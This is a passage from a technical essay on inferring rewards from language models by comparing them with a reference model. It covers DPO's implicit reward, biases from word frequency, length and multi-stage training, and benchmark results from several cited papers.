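Going from A to B is a large gain in the first column and a slight loss in the second, and we can't tell from the robot's movements which is right. But the same paper proves that, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same, all the compatible rewards give the same value for how much better one policy is than another, so even the raw $\ln\pi(a|x)$ is enough for that comparison. The choice of normalisation matters for predicting the effects of changing the environment or the discount factor, and for reading the reward as a description of what the agent likes.

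The paper's experiments compare inferred rewards with the true ones, which the MuJoCo results above don't do. The test environment has an action whose true reward is zero, so the method receives a correct normalisation, much as OptV received correct dynamics for the pendulum. With 200 recorded trajectories in which the expert seldom took that action, the method's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that also fixes the reward of one action. With 2,500 trajectories in which the expert took the zero-reward action more often, the error was 0.60 for the method and 0.70 for DeepPQR.

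A further experiment replaces the zero-reward action with a second dataset, which records the rewards that the same kind of agent received in different states, but not its actions. The average reward in each state is used as $g$, and the agent's own policy as $\mu$. With 5,000 such trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when the same method used the zero-reward action as its anchor. The normalisation is based here on a measurement, which hospital records might also supply if they contain patients' outcomes under standard care.

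However, the normalisation and the reference policy are separate choices, and this method makes only the first one explicit. Its model of behaviour still contains the uniform reference policy. The driver who turns left twice as often as right out of habit would therefore still appear to gain 0.69 more from a left turn than from a right one. The normalisation only moves the two rewards up or down together. They are 0.69 and 0 if the analyst sets the reward for turning right to zero, and 0.23 and −0.46 if the analyst uses a measured average reward of zero. (These numbers come from no published source.)

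## Language models compared with a reference model

For a language model, an action and its result are the same, unlike a robot's motor command and the movement it causes. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The new state is always the old text plus that token, so the ratio of two models' transition probabilities equals the ratio of their token probabilities. There are no separate environment dynamics to cancel, and the baseline dynamics and the reference policy are the same.

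From here on, $x$ is the prompt (the text the model responds to) and $y$ is a complete response with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The log ratio between a trained model $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a sum over tokens:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

Each text has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so the states form a tree. Unlike the ring of three positions, where a wrong baseline showed up as misfit, a tree has no loops, so any reference that gives every token some probability fits any language model perfectly. (This consequence comes from no published source.)

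### The implicit reward

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the classical order. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a pretrained model to imitate good responses. The developers then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, and finally train the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model. For each prompt, that last stage maximises

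$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference. This is the LMDP's trade-off with the whole response as a single step, so the optimal law has the same form as before:

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

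$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\ln Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because the sum runs over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on this. It assumes that a person prefers response $y$ to $y'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))})$. It then replaces each reward with $\beta\ln\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model's implicit reward, and trains the language model directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model.

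Any two language models give such a ratio, and the trained model is always optimal for the resulting reward. But training actually optimised that reward only if it maximised a reward minus a KL penalty towards this reference, with this $\beta$, and reached the optimum. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that at this optimum the reward minus $\beta$ times the log ratio is the same for every response the reference could produce. Without the penalty, this equality does not hold. The best policy then gives probability only to the highest-reward responses, so the ratio no longer shows how much worse the others are.

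DPO meets the condition because it defines the reward as the ratio. That reward may or may not match people's preferences beyond the pairs used in training. Either way, the inferred reward describes what training favoured, but doesn't establish whether a language model has goals.

### A preference that reverses

Suppose a trained model answers a question with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. The table shows how much more reward A appears to bring than B, in units of $\beta$, with three reference models. The last column gives the share of people who would prefer A according to DPO's formula if $\beta$ is 1. (The example comes from no published source.)

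| Reference probability of A / B | Log ratio for A | Log ratio for B | Advantage of A | People preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.18 | −0.22 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.69 | −0.56 | 1.25 | 78% |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | −0.29 | 0.69 | −0.98 | 27% |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the inferred preference reverses in the last one. A model that started at 80% and ended at 60% has moved away from A, even though A is still its usual answer. The inferred preference favours A exactly when the reference gives A less than 60%, so an analyst can tell the direction of the preference by knowing only whether the reference's figure is above or below 60%.

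### Frequency, fluency and length

The statistics of language can make a text generator look purposeful, as the river's current did for the drifting boat. Some words are common, some sequences are grammatical, and a long response has a lower probability than a short one because its probability is the product of more numbers below 1. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) point out that a pretrained model already contains a lot of this knowledge, for example about whether a program is syntactically valid.

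In an invented example, a pretrained model agrees to a request with "Sure" 20% of the time and with "Certainly" 2% of the time. Training then makes it more agreeable and doubles both figures. With a uniform reference, "Sure" seems to be worth 2.30 more than "Certainly", but only because it is ten times as common and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30. With the pretrained model as the reference, both words gain 0.69, which reflects the increase in agreeing and shows no preference between them.

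As with Uchibe's rat, comparing the fine-tuned model with its pretrained reference shows only the preferences that fine-tuning added, not those the model already had. If the model gave a polite reply nine times as often as a rude one before fine-tuning, and both probabilities are unchanged afterwards, the log ratio is zero for both replies and politeness doesn't appear in the inferred reward.

Length causes a further problem, because a uniform reference and no reference at all give opposite results. Maximum entropy IRL can drop the uniform baseline when every path has the same baseline probability, and for text that requires responses of equal length. Li and colleagues assume equal lengths in their derivation, with padding after shorter responses, but real responses differ. Suppose a model gives every token of two answers a probability of 0.37, whose logarithm is −1. One answer has 10 tokens,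 the other has 20, and the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens. (These numbers, too, come from no published source.)

| Comparison | 10-token answer | 20-token answer | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token equally likely | 105.1 | 210.3 | Long |
| No reference | −10 | −20 | Short |
| No reference, average per token | −1 | −1 | None |
| Reference with the same token probabilities as the model | 0 | 0 | None |

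Leaving out the reference amounts to setting $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)=1$ for every response. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes this as the standard assumption when the reference model isn't available. But no model could assign probability 1 to every response, because probabilities must sum to 1 over all responses. The resulting score therefore isn't a comparison with an agent that exerts no control.

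The length effect also matters for training. According to *ξ-DPO* (2026), simply deleting the reference from DPO creates an imbalance between chosen and rejected responses. SimPO (2024) therefore divides the log probability by the number of tokens. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) uses maximum entropy IRL to derive a reward from a single model and also arrives at the average log probability per token. Averaging removes the automatic penalty on length but not the effect of word frequency, so "Sure" still scores higher than "Certainly".

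### Reading a reward from one model

Li and colleagues argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function. Such a model assigns scores, called logits, to the possible next tokens and turns them into probabilities. They show that the logits solve an inverse reinforcement learning problem in which the training text serves as the demonstrations. The total reward of a response is then its log probability plus a constant that depends on the prompt. They note that responses frequent in the training data get a higher reward. This is the method's weakness for choosing a baseline, because a phrase can be frequent for reasons unrelated to its quality.

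The method was tested on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was right 70.2% of the time. Three other ways of getting a judgement from the same model without further training scored between 44.2% and 64.6%, and the best of the reward models trained on preferences scored 70.1%. The method's accuracy was 86.9% on the easy pairs but 49.4% on the hard ones, about the same as guessing. The trained reward models also did badly on the hard pairs, scoring between 37.7% and 56.1%.

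These scores establish that log probability is a useful signal of quality, but not that it is independent of word frequency and length, because Li and colleagues did not compare the model's log probabilities with those of a pretrained reference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned, so its log probabilities reflect both pretraining and fine-tuning. The comparison would need only one more model, the one Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned from.

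Another of their experiments changed the instructions instead of the model. They gave the same model a different description of its role for each of four fields and tested every version on all four. The version for academic topics chose the preferred response 76.9% of the time on academic questions, while the version for entertainment managed 30.4%, well below chance. The instruction was thus enough to reverse many preferences. An analyst who wanted to isolate its effect could divide the instructed model's probabilities by those of the same model without the instruction. General word frequencies would then largely cancel, and no earlier checkpoint would be necessary. (This suggestion comes from no published source.)

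Li and colleagues also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. This is weak evidence about what the original model was optimising, because rewarding a model for its own log probability makes its most likely answers even more likely, which raises scores whenever those answers are correct more often than the others. They warn that the same process could amplify biases from the training data, because the model would be rewarded for false or harmful text that fits its learned patterns.

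*LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and claims that the reward in the logits is unique. The proof selects the smallest reward that fits the data under the maximum entropy assumption, so it takes the uniform reference for granted and adds a convention for choosing among what remains. Even with the reference fixed, reward shaping can still move reward from one token to the next. Those shifts cancel over a complete response, so comparisons between whole responses are safer than comparisons between tokens. (The argument about shifts comes from no published source.)

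Word frequency matters less if the method always scores the same word. *TOPReward* (2026) shows a model a video of a robot, states that the robot completes a certain task, and uses the probability of the answer "True" as the reward. Every video is scored on the same answer, so the word's general frequency is the same for all of them. However, the method measures the model's judgement of the robot rather than inferring a reward from the model's own writing habits.

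### New wording and new subjects

An implicit reward can be inaccurate for responses outside the training data even when the reference is correct. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit reward models with the starting model as the reference and compared them with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the response. Both kinds used the same starting models, preference pairs and loss function.

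In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained four language models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. The preferred responses included "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones included "My judgement: no". Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly. When the wording changed, for example to "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

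An accuracy of 2% means that the preference had almost completely reversed. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so raising the probability of "yes" tends to lower the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, such as "certainly". Likewise, training against "no" can raise the probability of "nope". The log ratio measures these changes correctly, but an analyst who treated it as the model's preference for agreement would get the sign wrong. The baseline doesn't cause this error, because the reference was exactly the model that training started from.

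The effect was smaller but clear with real preference data. The table gives accuracies averaged over six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
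| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit rewards did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave explaining that advantage to future work. *AgentRM* (2025) also found that explicit reward modelling did best on tasks for AI agents, ahead of implicit rewards and of asking a language model to judge.

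Razin and colleagues also tested whether the reference makes implicit rewards sensitive to wording. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they trained a version whose reward was $\ln\pi(y|x)$, with no reference, and it showed the same pattern as the version with one, so the reference isn't the cause. But the choice of reference can still matter when inferring a reward from a finished model. Both versions learned from labelled pairs, and training could compensate for a missing reference by changing $\pi$. An analyst who swaps references afterwards has a fixed $\pi$, so the whole difference goes into the inferred reward, as in the example with A and B.

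Another of their experiments shows that a ratio can detect a preference that doesn't appear in a model's output. They trained a small model, Pythia-1B, to prefer valid round trips through a network, visiting every point once, over invalid ones. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid trip in 99.3% of new pairs, yet the model never produced a valid trip when asked for one. Both results are possible because the reward depends on the relative change in a response's probability. A response that rises from one in a billion to one in a million gains 6.9 nats but will probably never appear in the model's output.

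### Several stages, or a missing starting point

Computing an implicit reward requires both the trained model and its reference, as *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, states. The choice of reference is partly a matter of convention. *Reward Auditor* says it is typically the base model from which fine-tuning began, while *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) says it is often the model after supervised fine-tuning. These are the same model if training had only one stage, but with more stages the two choices can give opposite answers.

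The numbers from the A and B example show how. Suppose the pretrained model chose A 30% of the time, supervised fine-tuning raised this to 80%, and preference training lowered it to 60%. Fine-tuning moved the model towards A by 2.23 nats, and preference training moved it back by 0.98. The total is the 1.25 that we get by comparing the final model with the pretrained one. All three figures are correct, but only the −0.98 can be the reward from preference training. Supervised fine-tuning imitates examples without a KL penalty, so its 2.23 describes how those examples differed from the pretrained model's habits. (This analysis and the rest of the calculations below come from no published source.)

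Even when every stage has a KL penalty, one can't read the sum of the rewards from the overall ratio. If two stages use rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ with penalties $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the log ratio between the last model and the first is

$$\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

Suppose the first stage rewards A by 0.1 more than B with $\beta_1 = 0.1$, and the second rewards B by 0.2 more than A with $\beta_2 = 0.5$. The summed rewards favour B by 0.1, but the overall log ratio favours A by 0.6, because the lighter penalty in the first stage let its reward move the model further. An analyst with all the checkpoints should therefore take the log ratio of each model to the one before it and multiply by that stage's $\beta$.

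The predecessor often isn't public. A related model can take its place, but small differences add up over a long response. If the substitute gives each token a probability 5% lower than the true starting model, the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference rises by 10.3 nats for a 200-token response and 5.1 for a 100-token one. The trained model then seems to favour long responses. Averaging per token would remove this error, but not one that affects some words more than others.

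If two available models started from the same missing checkpoint, the analyst can divide one model's probabilities by the other's. The checkpoint cancels, as the shared streets did for the groups of drivers in Yokohama, and the logarithm of the ratio gives the difference between the two models' rewards, each divided by its own $\beta$. This can show whether one company's training favoured caution more than another's, but not whether both favoured it.

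The training settings can also sometimes rule out a substitute reference. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal law implies that the log ratios of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most 10. If they differ by more, the reference is wrong or training didn't end at the assumed optimum. Meeting this limit is little evidence that the reference is right, since all three references in the A and B example would meet it.
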